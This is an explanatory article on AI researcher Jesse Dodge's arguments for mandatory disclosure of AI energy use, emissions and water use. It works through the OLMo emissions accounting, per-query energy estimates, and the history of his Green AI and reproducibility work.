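# Jesse Dodge on mandatory reporting of AI's energy use and emissions

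## Who is Jesse Dodge, and what does an AI emissions report measure?

Jesse Dodge is an AI researcher who studies how much computing AI systems need and how that computing affects the climate. He argues that the companies building AI know how much energy they use and carbon they emit, that the public does not, and that voluntary disclosure has not fixed this. Disclosure means publishing figures on energy use, emissions or water use, whether by choice or by law. Mandatory reporting is disclosure required by law, with a penalty for failing to report.

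Many of the figures that do reach the public come from outsiders. In November 2026, a Harvard University study estimated that even before the AI boom had really got going, the 400 largest US data centers emitted more in one year than Denmark, according to an Associated Press story in The Energy Mix, *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026). In September, the Sustainable AI Group, whose founders come from the AI field, had a new dashboard estimating the relative energy use of commercial models, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) observed in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that developers of proprietary models do not typically document their energy use or environmental impact. Dodge is the last-named author of that study, and most of the worked figures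 below come from it.

### Dodge's work at Ai2

In September 2025, Dodge's personal web page listed him as a senior research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Ai2 releases far more of its work than most leading AI labs do. It publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, code and evaluation tools, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*.

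The institute's main language models are called OLMo. Dodge worked on many parts of the project, and his author page in the ACL Anthology, *Jesse Dodge*, lists the OLMo paper and the one on Dolma, the three-trillion-token text collection that Ai2 built for training language models. OLMo matters to the argument about disclosure because Ai2 trained the models itself, so Dodge and his colleagues could log the electricity as the chips drew it. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do that for those companies' models.

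It is less certain whether Dodge still works at Ai2. Ai2 is the last employer Dodge lists, but that listing is more than a year old. GeekWire reported in 2026 that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, but it did not name Dodge among them.

Dodge earned his doctorate in language technologies from Carnegie Mellon University in 2020. Since then, he has worked on reproducibility and on efficiency, meaning ways to get the same result from less computing. He created a checklist that major conferences used to prompt authors to report how they ran their experiments. The bibliography *Jesse Dodge* on the CSAuthors site includes three papers directly about energy: *Green AI* (2020), *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022) and the 2025 study of OLMo. Dodge's own list of press coverage includes 2024 appearances on NPR and the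 BBC World Service to talk about AI's climate impact.

### Training, development and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that computers adjust during training as they work through text. OLMo 2 7B has about 7 billion parameters, and Ai2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words.

Model development is the work before the final training run, including experiments, failed runs and tuning. It can be extensive. Morrison and colleagues counted 375 development runs for Ai2's 7-billion-parameter models alone. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Almost all the published figures that the team found in 2025 covered only the final training of the released model, so a figure for "training emissions" may not include development, let alone inference.

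The energy used for inference is also hard to sum up in one number. The team sent the same 2,400 chat prompts to OLMo 2 7B on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. When all the prompts arrived at once, the chip used 0.018 kilowatt-hours. When they arrived at about one per second, it used 0.358, roughly twenty times as much, because a GPU can process many requests together with little more energy than it needs for one. A company's published "energy per request" therefore depends partly on how busy its servers were.

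### From electricity to emissions

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is the total it uses over time, measured in watt-hours. Ai2 trained these models on Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw at most 700 watts each, so a chip running at full power for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours. Technical papers use the two words loosely (the OLMo study gives its megawatt-hours under the heading "power usage"), but emissions depend on energy. Power matters more to grid operators, who have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. During the OLMo 2 7B run, the average chip drew over 600 watts while training and just over 100 whenever the system paused to save its progress.

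Morrison and colleagues took those readings from one server at intervals of less than a second and multiplied by the number of servers. They measured only the GPUs, so they call their result a lower bound. The developers of Meta's Llama models had instead assumed that every chip ran at full power throughout, which overstates the chips' own energy use. Neither shortcut is unreasonable, but two companies using different ones could run identical jobs and publish different energy figures.

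A data center also uses electricity for things other than computing, mostly cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours of overhead. The operator of Ai2's Texas cluster gave a PUE range of 1.1 to 1.2, and the team used 1.2 to be cautious.

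The last ingredient is carbon intensity, the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity on a given grid. The unit is carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts different greenhouse gases on one scale. Austin Energy, the utility that supplies the Texas cluster, most recently reported 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Put together, these give the operational emissions, meaning those from the electricity used to develop, train and run models:

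**emissions = energy used by the computers × PUE × carbon intensity**

Morrison and colleagues list 157 megawatt-hours of energy use and 52 tonnes of emissions for OLMo 2 7B. Multiplying 157,000 kilowatt-hours by 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour gives 52,124 kilograms, or about 52 tonnes.

This calculation doesn't include the PUE of 1.2, which would raise the total from 52 tonnes to about 63. The 157 megawatt-hours probably already include the overhead, which would mean the computers themselves used about 131. Another row in the study supports this reading. The development runs for the 7-billion-parameter models, nearly all calculated with the same cluster's figures, used 196 megawatt-hours over 269,000 GPU-hours. That is about 729 watts per chip, more than an H100 can draw. Dividing by 1.2 gives 607 watts, which fits the logged readings.

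The figures for the larger OLMo 2 13B are harder to reconcile. Ai2 trained it in Iowa, with a PUE of 1.12 and a carbon intensity of 0.351, and the study reports 230 megawatt-hours and 101 tonnes. The formula yields 90 tonnes. Applying the PUE twice yields 101, so double counting is a plausible but unproven cause. The 11-tonne discrepancy doesn't change anything important about the study, but readers can find it only because the team published the inputs as well as the total.

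### Why the location has to be in the report

Suppose Ai2 had trained OLMo 2 7B somewhere else, with the same 157 megawatt-hours going into the building.

| Electricity supply | Carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower, counted as zero | 0 | 0 |
| A hypothetical clean grid | 0.05 | 8 |
| Austin Energy, Texas | 0.332 | 52 |
| The supply implied by the OLMo 7B Twin figures | about 0.61 | about 96 |

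The bottom row comes from a real pair of training runs. Ai2 trained one of the original OLMo 7B models on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs entirely on hydroelectric power, and a "Twin" of it elsewhere. The LUMI run used 149 megawatt-hours and the Twin 114. Morrison and colleagues put the emissions at zero for the first and 70 tonnes for the second, so the run that used about 30% more electricity has the lower emissions by far. (The zero is partly a convention. The study also enters zero water for the LUMI run, while noting elsewhere that hydroelectric plants lose water to evaporation.)

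Readers can therefore learn very little about a developer's energy use from a total in tonnes alone. Google's Gemma team published a single figure of 131 tonnes for training its 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, without the electricity use or carbon intensity behind it. That figure would correspond to about 395 megawatt-hours on the Austin grid and about 2,600 on the hypothetical clean grid. The Llama reports gave more detail but changed method. The first used the US average carbon intensity, the second did not specify one, and the third used a regional figure, so differences in reported emissions across the three generations partly reflect the changes in method.

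### The local grid or purchased power

Even when the location is known, a company can report two quite different emissions figures for the same electricity. Corporate accounts usually follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard that classes emissions from purchased electricity as "Scope 2". Location-based accounting multiplies the electricity used by the average carbon intensity of the data center's local grid. Market-based accounting lets a company that has a contract with a wind farm, or holds certificates for renewable power, use the carbon intensity of that supply instead.

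If a company bought wind certificates covering all 157 megawatt-hours of the Texas run, its market-based figure would fall to zero. Its location-based figure would stay at 52 tonnes, and the same power plants would still have supplied the building.

Market-based figures give a company credit for paying for clean power, and a long contract can help get a new wind or solar farm built. But certificates can come from plants that would have run anyway, or that generate at hours when the data center is drawing on gas. Someone who wants to know what a data center adds to demand on a local grid needs the location-based figure. Morrison and colleagues used local carbon intensities throughout, so their tonnages are not comparable with a company total that subtracts purchased clean power. A company-wide total also lumps a model's training together with everything else the company runs.

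### Emissions from making the hardware

The figures so far exclude embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and the buildings, including mining and manufacturing. The usual method is to estimate a machine's manufacturing emissions, spread them over its working life and assign each job a share based on the hours it used. Nvidia does not publish the figure for its GPUs, so Morrison and colleagues used an earlier estimate of 3,700 kilograms for a server with eight of them, or 463 kilograms per chip. Over an assumed four-year life, that comes to about 0.013 kilograms per chip per hour of use.

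For OLMo 2 7B, this comes to very roughly 3 tonnes if the chips averaged about 600 watts, a small addition to the 52 tonnes of operational emissions. On the hypothetical clean grid, operational emissions would fall to 8 tonnes, and on hydropower the 3 tonnes would be nearly the whole footprint. The cleaner the electricity, the more a full accounting depends on the manufacturing estimate, which is the least certain number in it. The full lifecycle runs from raw materials through development, training and inference to disposal, but the team could not comprehensively measure transport or the disposal of old hardware without proprietary data from other industries.

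## What does Dodge say companies should disclose, and should the law require it?

Dodge made his fullest public case for disclosure in a February 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *Understanding And Curbing Generative AI’s Energy Consumption*. He said there was almost no transparency about embodied emissions, and he hoped researchers would make progress on measuring them within a year or two. But most of the interview was about figures he believed companies already had. He said they were "certainly keeping track" of their water, electricity and emissions, and published little because the numbers would not make them look environmentally friendly.

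He gave no source for this, but a later Google paper offers some support. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company logs the power its AI servers draw, and gives results going back to May 2024. So Google has detailed records from within months of the interview, but it did not publish a per-prompt figure until August 2025. The Google team suggests a more innocent reason for the industry's silence, that nobody had agreed on a method. Both explanations could be true, but Google's energy use per prompt had fallen 33-fold by the time it published, and that flattering timing fits Dodge's account of the incentives.

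### Who would use the figures

The interview's main example of secrecy was The Dalles, a city in Oregon where Google runs data centers. Dodge cited reports that their water use had nearly tripled in five years and exceeded a quarter of the city's total. According to Green Building Advisor's *As Use of A.I. Soars, So Does the Energy and Water*, a reprint of a Yale Environment 360 article from the same month, the city sued in 2022 to keep Google's water use secret from farmers, environmentalists and Native American tribes. The public found out when the city dropped the suit in early 2023 and released the records. If the law had required Google to publish its water use, the suit would have been pointless.

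Dodge's other example was an unnamed coal power station in Virginia. He said it had stayed open past its planned closure because data centers in the region had increased electricity demand. A company's market-based emissions figure might not reflect this effect.

Dodge also wanted figures for his own use. Researchers who rent cloud computing can choose which data center runs their jobs, and he said he needed to know which ones had lower emissions or water use. He said cloud providers were "just not doing that today". This was a little too sweeping. A year earlier, he had praised Microsoft's Azure cloud for reporting the carbon intensity of its local grids, which made his 2022 study of cloud emissions possible.

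Dodge does not specify in any of these statements how detailed the figures should be or how often companies should publish them. A company-wide annual total would not be much use to a farmer near The Dalles, who needs one site's water use. Nor would it help much in choosing a data center, because a researcher needs carbon intensity by location, and preferably by hour, since Dodge has also recommended running jobs when the grid is cleaner.

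### From an industry commitment to a legal requirement

In a February 2023 opinion article for Fast Company, also available as Fast Company Middle East's *AI can help address climate change*, Dodge pointed out that fashion brands and manufacturers had started to report their environmental impact, and called for "an industry-wide commitment to transparency" from AI as well. He wrote as a member of the industry ("we, as an industry, are not cooperating"). He was not yet asking for a law, and did not mention legislation, regulators or penalties.

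The idea of a legal duty first appears a year later, in a reporter's paraphrase. David Berreby wrote in the Yale article, dated February 6, 2024, that according to Dodge an AI might someday be able, "or be legally obligated", to tell users the water and carbon impact of each request. Berreby quoted Dodge as saying this would be "a fantastic tool that would help the environment". In that quote, Dodge endorsed the tool but didn't say whether a law should require it.

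His answer on Science Friday ten days later is better evidence. Dodge had spent the previous week in Washington, talking to people in the House and Senate about transparency legislation. The host, Ira Flatow, brought up Senator Ed Markey's new bill, which Dodge described as mostly guidelines and encouragement. He called such a framework "the first step". He said transparency had to extend across the whole industry, and that a more impactful law "might require transparency much more broadly". When Flatow asked whether the public had a right to know about AI's energy and water use, Dodge replied, "Oh, absolutely."

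This is the strongest of Dodge's statements in these interviews and articles, but it only partly supports the label "mandatory". He clearly thought voluntary guidelines would not be enough, and "require" means a legal duty. But he said "might", and he did not mention a penalty, an agency to enforce the rule or an exemption for smaller companies. Dodge seems to lean toward mandatory reporting, but he has not proposed a scheme for it.

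His later interviews don't clearly go further. The summary of the June 2024 POLITICO Tech episode *How much energy does AI use?* mentions "some policymakers and activists" who want to end the secrecy, but it does not attribute that position to Dodge. His press page also lists interviews with DW News and the BBC World Service and two San Francisco Examiner articles from April and May 2024. The listed titles are about climate and water, not regulation. The 2025 OLMo study has a passage on policy, but Dodge shares that passage with his co-authors. The claim that Dodge himself wants a legal requirement therefore depends mainly on one radio answer from almost three years ago.

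The case for going beyond voluntary disclosure has probably strengthened since then. Dodge told Science Friday that transparency had improved somewhat over the previous year or two. According to *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), transparency has declined in recent years, even as AI's environmental costs have grown.

### The light bulb claim

Dodge's best-known number comes from Kerr's *Artificial intelligence's thirst for electricity*, which NPR's *Morning Edition* broadcast on July 10, 2024. He said that one ChatGPT query used about as much electricity as a light bulb does in 20 minutes. The written version, NPR's *AI brings soaring emissions for Google and Microsoft*, called this "back-of-the-napkin math". Neither version gave the bulb's wattage, which matters a lot:

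- A 9-watt LED bulb uses 3 watt-hours in 20 minutes.
- A 60-watt incandescent bulb uses 20 watt-hours.

Dodge probably meant the LED. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries had estimated that a GPT-3.5 query used about 3 watt-hours, based on public hardware specifications and assumptions about the length of a typical exchange. Dodge may have converted that estimate into minutes of light, though NPR did not report his calculation.

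OpenAI and Google both published much lower figures in 2025. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, in a parenthetical remark in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post mostly about other things. Like Dodge, he compared the energy to a light bulb's use, saying a query would power a high-efficiency bulb for "a couple of minutes". That implies a bulb of about 10 watts, which would use 3.4 watt-hours in Dodge's 20 minutes, or ten times Altman's figure.

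Altman did not explain how OpenAI had calculated the number or whether it covered cooling and idle servers. An "average query" might or might not include images and long reasoning tasks. Elsworth and colleagues complained that this made the number impossible to compare with other estimates.

Google published a breakdown of its own figure, 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025. AI chips account for 0.14 watt-hours, and the processors and memory that support them account for 0.06. Idle backup machines and data center overhead add about 0.02 each. If Google had counted only the AI chips, and only in its most efficient data centers, the figure would have been 0.10. The 0.24 figure excludes training, the outside networks that carry the prompt, and the user's own device.

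| Query | Energy (watt-hours) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, de Vries (2023) | About 3 | Outside estimate |
| ChatGPT, Dodge (July 2024) | 3 with a 9-watt bulb, 20 with a 60-watt bulb | Working not given |
| Average ChatGPT query, Altman (June 2025) | About 0.34 | Company figure, method not given |
| Median Gemini text prompt, Elsworth and colleagues (August 2025) | 0.24 | Company measurement, method published |

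Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt is a median, so nobody can multiply it by the number of prompts to get Gemini's total. The team ranked Google's models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt and reported that model's average. They chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and pulls up the mean. This is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but it can hide much of the total. If 90 prompts out of 100 used 0.24 watt-hours each and the other 10 used 10 watt-hours each, the median would still be 0.24, but the mean would be about 1.2. Dodge said on NPR that millions of queries add up, and checking that requires the mean.

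Google's figure also covers only text. Plautz (2025), in *Google offers peek into AI’s energy use*, noted that the figure left out images, video and particularly complex responses, and reported that skeptics immediately pushed back.

The emissions and water figures also have gaps. Google reported 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt, using a market-based carbon intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour for its electricity. Its location-based intensity for the same year was 345 grams, which would raise the total to about 0.09 grams, including Google's allowance for hardware. The water figure, 0.26 milliliters or about five drops, covers cooling at the data center. It excludes the water that power plants use to generate the electricity, which researchers say would make the total far higher, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

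### Was Dodge's number wrong?

Dodge's claim is almost certainly wrong for a typical text query in 2025, but it's harder to tell whether it was wrong when he spoke to NPR in July 2024. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies that the median Gemini prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. That would run a 9-watt bulb for more than 50 minutes, so his claim would have been too low for Gemini.

But Dodge was talking about ChatGPT, and the evidence for ChatGPT points the other way. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical query to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024, used about 0.3 watt-hours. Google's figure for that spring was more than 20 times as high. At least part of the gap probably comes from differences in method or from wrong assumptions about GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. Google's service may really have used that much more energy per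 query, but only OpenAI could confirm or correct the estimate for ChatGPT.

This weakens the light bulb claim as evidence that AI uses a lot of energy, and people should stop quoting it as a current figure. It also supports Dodge's complaint that outsiders had to guess. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, noted at the time that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all declined to share useful numbers when reporters investigated AI's energy use in 2025. The reporters used Meta's openly available Llama models as stand-ins, and their estimates ranged from 114 joules (about 0.03 watt-hours) per response for a small model to 6,706 joules (about 1.9 watt-hours) for the largest. Elsworth and colleagues found that two published test methods gave results that differed by a factor of six even for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. In August 2025, Fast Company Middle East compared Google's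 figure of 0.24 watt-hours with an outside estimate of up to 40 watt-hours for GPT-5.

Outsiders have since become better at estimating models' energy use. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* is based on more than 2,400 test runs of open models on known hardware. It matches each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, then uses their measured power draw to estimate the closed model's energy use per token. Heatmap News reported that the estimates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's larger models were nearly four times those for the smaller ones, and that no AI company had published such a comparison of its own models. The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, hopes that any developer who thinks the estimates are wrong will "prove it with some actual data".

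To convert energy use into emissions, the dashboard has to assume where the electricity comes from. By default, it assumes on-site gas generation at 640 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.45. Google reports a PUE of 1.09 and a market-based carbon intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. For the same computing, the dashboard's defaults give about nine times the emissions that Google's figures do. Users can change both settings, but for most commercial models they can't know which values are right.

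Google's 33-fold improvement is harder to reconcile with another of Dodge's statements. He told Science Friday that he did not expect the most capable AI systems to become a lot more efficient, because the amount of computing that expensive systems required had grown more than 300,000-fold in seven or eight years. Google attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and another 1.4-fold to keeping its machines busier. Google's results do not quite refute him, since the savings came partly from smaller models and the median prompt may not go to the most capable one. But they show how quickly a per-query figure can go out of date. If a law required companies to publish one only at a model's launch, users would learn little from it a year later.

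### AI as an "accelerant"

Flatow also asked Dodge about the view that AI's benefits to society could outweigh its emissions. Dave Patterson, a Google researcher who co-wrote the company's 2025 paper, gave Yale Environment 360 an example of such a benefit. He said AI could guide pilots to routes that leave fewer contrails, the vapor trails that, according to the article, cause more than a third of aviation's warming effect. If every airline did this, he said, it would save more CO2 than all AI emitted in 2020.

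Dodge agreed that the argument had some merit. Ai2 had teams using AI to model the climate and track wildfires and endangered species. But he called AI "an accelerant", a general-purpose tool that helps people do whatever they are already trying to do, including extract more oil. He had used the same word in his Fast Company article a year earlier.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from a list of helpful uses that AI is good for the climate, but it does not show that the harmful uses are larger. A recent paper tries to show that they are, at least for energy. In *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, Roberts (2026) interviewed Holly Alpine, who quit Microsoft over its work for oil and gas companies, and the Purdue University economist Maksym Chepeliev. They argue that AI tools for oil and gas production outweigh AI's help to clean energy, and raise global emissions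 by as much as 1.8 billion tons a year. Roberts challenged both the model and the accounting behind that estimate.

The reports Dodge wants would not show what people use AI for, which is an important omission if he is right about accelerants. He told Science Friday that these uses are potentially more impactful than the emissions from the AI itself. A company that ran two identical computing jobs, one to track wildfires and the other to find oil, would report the same electricity, water and hardware for both. In the Fast Company article, Dodge addressed AI's uses by asking the industry to "make conscious decisions" to support helpful applications, but he did not ask companies to disclose what their customers use AI for.

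## How did Dodge's work move from efficient computing to the full lifecycle?

Dodge first treated AI's energy use as something for researchers to address in their own papers. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, asked researchers to report how much computing a result took as well as its accuracy. They used "Red AI" for research that gets better results by using massive computing power, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without using more computing power. Red AI was dominant. Of the papers they sampled from ACL, a leading conference on language processing, 90% aimed for better accuracy and 10% for better efficiency.

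The paper also popularized an estimate that the computing used in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling roughly every four months. Dodge still uses the figure, and on Science Friday in 2024 he applied it to "the last maybe seven or eight years". The original estimate stops in 2018, so it does not cover ChatGPT or anything later.

### Computing cost beside accuracy

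Schwartz and colleagues summed up where the cost comes from in one line:

**Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H**

The computation needed to produce a result (R) is proportional to the product of three factors: the computation needed to process one example (E), the size of the training dataset (D) and the number of experiments used to tune the model's settings (H). A team that doubles E, doubles D and runs ten times as many experiments uses 40 times as much computation. H is the easiest factor to overlook, because researchers can publish one successful model without mentioning the attempts before it. The paper cites a case in which Google researchers trained over 12,800 networks while searching for a better design.

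The team considered asking labs to report carbon emissions but decided against it because emissions depend on the local electricity supply, so two labs running the same experiment would report different numbers. They also decided against electricity use, which depends on the hardware. They chose to count floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications a computer performs, because the count is the same across locations and hardware.

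Counting operations is a sensible way to compare two algorithms, but it is not much use for measuring climate impact, since the same operations can run on hydropower or coal. Dodge's team rejected carbon figures in 2019 because they vary by place, and he later wanted them for almost the same reason.

The proposal involved little compulsion. The team called Green AI "a valuable option not an exclusive mandate", although they suggested that conferences could require papers to plot accuracy against the amount of computing used. They also wanted research to be accessible enough for an undergraduate with a laptop to do publishable work. Dodge and Schwartz were still making both arguments in March 2021 on Changelog's podcast episode *Green AI*. By September 2023 Dodge sounded gloomier about access. Graduate students used to drive their own research projects, he said in Capital Brief's *AI is growing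 at an extraordinary pace. So is its carbon footprint*, and "that's absolutely unfeasible now".

### What happened when conferences required answers

Dodge has also helped run a small experiment in required reporting, the NLP (natural language processing) Reproducibility Checklist, which grew out of *Show Your Work* (2019), a paper he led. From 2020, several conferences required authors to complete the checklist before submitting. Authors had to indicate whether their paper gave the computing hardware, the number of parameters and the number of training runs, among other things. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for 2021 also included the average runtime "or estimated energy cost", so authors could report the time and omit energy.

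Authors had to answer, but they did not have to disclose. "No" was an acceptable response to every item.

In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analyzed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Reporting was higher on eight of ten items than in 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge's earlier team had checked by hand. This comparison makes the checklist look more effective than it was, because authors were now reporting on their own papers. At NeurIPS 2019, a machine learning conference with a similar form, 38.8% of authors said they had provided code, but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7%. After the initial rise, reporting rates barely changed from one conference to the next.

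Among submissions that did not share their code, only 29.8% reported every item on computing efficiency, and 21.2% reported none. Outsiders would struggle most to estimate the computing used for these papers, much as they do with commercial models.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to add accountability. By then ACL Rolling Review, the field's shared peer-review system, had already built a broader checklist partly on Dodge's. The EMNLP conference released the completed forms for its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 of those responses. The form tells authors to explain each "no". In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations were blank or ran to ten words or fewer. (Word count is a crude test. "Not applicable to our work" counts as a failure, and may be perfectly true.)

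The section on experiments, which includes the computing budget, had the highest compliance and the lowest share of poor explanations, while over half of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. This is mildly encouraging for Dodge's case because it suggests that people who have the numbers will often report them when a form includes the question. But Jinnath and Zhao found no public forms for the conference's industry track, and neither checklist came with an audit or a penalty, so the results are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a law.

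### Carbon by region and by the hour

In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022), Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues argued that cloud providers should show customers the emissions from the machines those customers rent. Three of the ten authors worked at Microsoft, whose Azure cloud was the test case.

They used a standard called software carbon intensity (SCI), from the nonprofit Green Software Foundation:

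**SCI = ((E × I) + M) per R**

The letters mean different things from those in the 2019 equation. E is energy in kilowatt-hours, I is carbon intensity, M is a share of the hardware's embodied emissions and R is a unit of work, here one training job. The standard does not let a company lower its score by buying offsets or renewable certificates. Dodge and colleagues left M for future work and measured only the GPUs, so their results are underestimates. In a test server, the GPU drew 74% of the power used by the GPU, processors and memory together.

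Most carbon accounts use a grid's average carbon intensity for I, but the 2022 team used the marginal intensity, meaning the emissions from whichever power plants produce more when somebody adds demand. A grid that runs mostly on nuclear power has a low average, but if a gas plant covers each extra megawatt, a new training job there adds emissions from that plant. The team thought marginal figures were better for deciding where and when to run a job. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rules on purchased electricity don't allow them, and the team wanted that guidance revisited. Morrison and colleagues used averages in the 2025 OLMo study, so the tonnages in the two papers are not directly comparable.

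The 2022 team measured the energy use of 11 training jobs and calculated what each would have emitted in 16 Azure regions. The largest job, training a language model with 6.1 billion parameters, used 13.8 megawatt-hours in eight days on 256 GPUs before the team stopped it about 13% of the way through. A complete run would have taken 60 days and used about 103.5 megawatt-hours. It would have emitted about 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the cleanest region, at roughly 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 78 tonnes in the dirtiest, at 755 grams.

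When Dodge summarized this result in Fast Company Middle East, he overstated the model's size. He described it as about a tenth the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but it was closer to one twenty-ninth. His claim that changing region can cut emissions by "up to 75%" is about right; the paper's figures give 73% or 74%.

Changing the hour was less reliable. The team tested two methods with electricity data from 2020: waiting for the best time to start, and pausing whenever the grid got dirtier. These were the average savings across the 16 regions:

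| Job | Normal length | Best start within 24 hours | Pausing, 24 extra hours allowed | Pausing, double the time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image model (DenseNet 201) | 25 minutes | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small language model (BERT) | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter model, partial run | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

An eight-day job runs through both clean and dirty hours whenever it starts. Letting it take 16 days would have cut emissions by 11.4% on average and about 25% in the best region, but a company racing to release a model is unlikely to wait that long. These savings also assume perfect knowledge of future carbon intensity, but forecasts reached only 24 hours ahead.

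Location is the most useful information for the big training runs that account for most of the emissions in this study, while hourly data is more useful for short jobs with flexible deadlines. But choosing a region also has drawbacks that the study did not measure, such as higher prices or the energy needed to move the training data.

### The full account for OLMo

Dodge and his 2022 co-authors had already recommended recording emissions from the first exploratory runs through deployment. Others were moving the same way. A review also called *Green AI* (2025) found that early definitions of the term centered on efficiency and that later work extended it to the whole lifecycle.

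Morrison and colleagues tried to do this accounting for Ai2's OLMo models. They put the main responsibility on the developers training the largest models and also wanted figures from chipmakers.

| Stage | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) | Water (thousand liters) |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | 159 | 843 |
| Final training runs | 312 | 1,921 |
| Making the hardware | 22 | 5 |
| **Total** | **493** | **2,769** |

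If Ai2 had reported only its final training runs, as most developers that report anything do, it would have left out the 37% of these emissions that came from development. Development work is the H in the 2019 equation, and the team believed they were the first to publish its environmental impact for a large language model. The 813 development runs produced only about half the emissions of final training, presumably because most were far shorter than a full run. The ratio could be very different for another developer, and there is almost no public data for comparison.

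Multiplying the manufacturing estimate of about 0.013 kilograms per GPU-hour by the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours gives the hardware figure of about 22 tonnes.

The estimate of embodied emissions is probably the weakest number in the study. It uses another paper's figure for the server and spreads the emissions over every hour of an assumed four-year life, including hours when a chip sits idle. If Ai2's GPUs were in use only half the time, a fair share for this project would be nearer 44 tonnes. In early 2024 Dodge had hoped for progress on embodied emissions within a year or two, but the 2025 paper calls them "still an enigma".

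Almost all the water evaporated at power plants. The team assumed the data centers used none for cooling. They estimated water use at 1.29 liters per kilowatt-hour for the Texas cluster and 3.10 for the one in Iowa. OLMo 2 13B, trained in Iowa, used less than 50% more electricity than OLMo 2 7B but more than four times as much water.

Part of that gap may be an error. The study lists 892,000 liters of water for the 13B model, but its formula gives 799,000. Applying the PUE twice gives 894,000, and the model's emissions figure has the same pattern, so double counting seems more likely. Correcting it would lower the project's water total by about 3%.

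Other omissions make the reported totals too low. The team logged only GPU power. If GPUs accounted for 74% of server power, as in the 2022 test, the true energy use would be about 35% higher, though that test used a much older machine with a single GPU. The study also leaves out transport and the disposal of old hardware. The 493-tonne figure is therefore best read as a minimum for Ai2 and a very rough guide for anyone else.

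### How soon use overtakes training

Ai2 did not serve these models to the public, so Morrison and colleagues simulated inference with 2,400 prompts. OLMo 2 7B used an average of 0.15 watt-hours per request when requests arrived at about one per second, and 0.0075 watt-hours when they all arrived at once.

At the Texas grid's carbon intensity, the slower case produces about 0.05 grams per request. The model's 52 tonnes of training emissions therefore equal those from about 1.05 billion requests, or 20.9 billion if the requests arrive together. (The inference emissions appear to leave out the data center's overhead. Including a PUE of 1.2 would lower the first figure to about 875 million.)

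Those numbers, though large for a research institute, are small for a popular chatbot. According to the team, the biggest providers were producing up to hundreds of billions of tokens a day. At the test's average of about 200 tokens per answer, 100 billion tokens is 500 million answers. A service producing that many answers a day would pass 1.05 billion in just over two days and 20.9 billion in six weeks.

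The simulation used conditions that kept the models' energy use low. It ran on one GPU, excluded the energy needed to keep the model loaded in memory, and used fairly short prompts and answers. A model that writes long chains of reasoning would reach the crossover sooner.

### Why efficiency stopped looking sufficient

In 2019 the hope was that researchers who could see how much computing their work used would find ways to reduce it. Many did, at least for inference. In the same test, with all requests arriving at once, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, used 0.011 kilowatt-hours, while the older and larger Llama 2 13B used 0.034.

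But developers got those efficient small models partly by training them for much longer. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of text and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Its reported emissions rose from 31 tonnes for Llama 2 7B to 420 tonnes for Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than Ai2's final training runs combined. Meta changed its methods between the two reports, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but there is little doubt that emissions rose.

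People also find more uses for cheaper models. Morrison and colleagues suggest that this may be an instance of Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. The paradox is that people tend to use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently. Google's 33-fold cut in energy per prompt would reduce the total energy used for prompts only if the number of prompts grew less than 33-fold.

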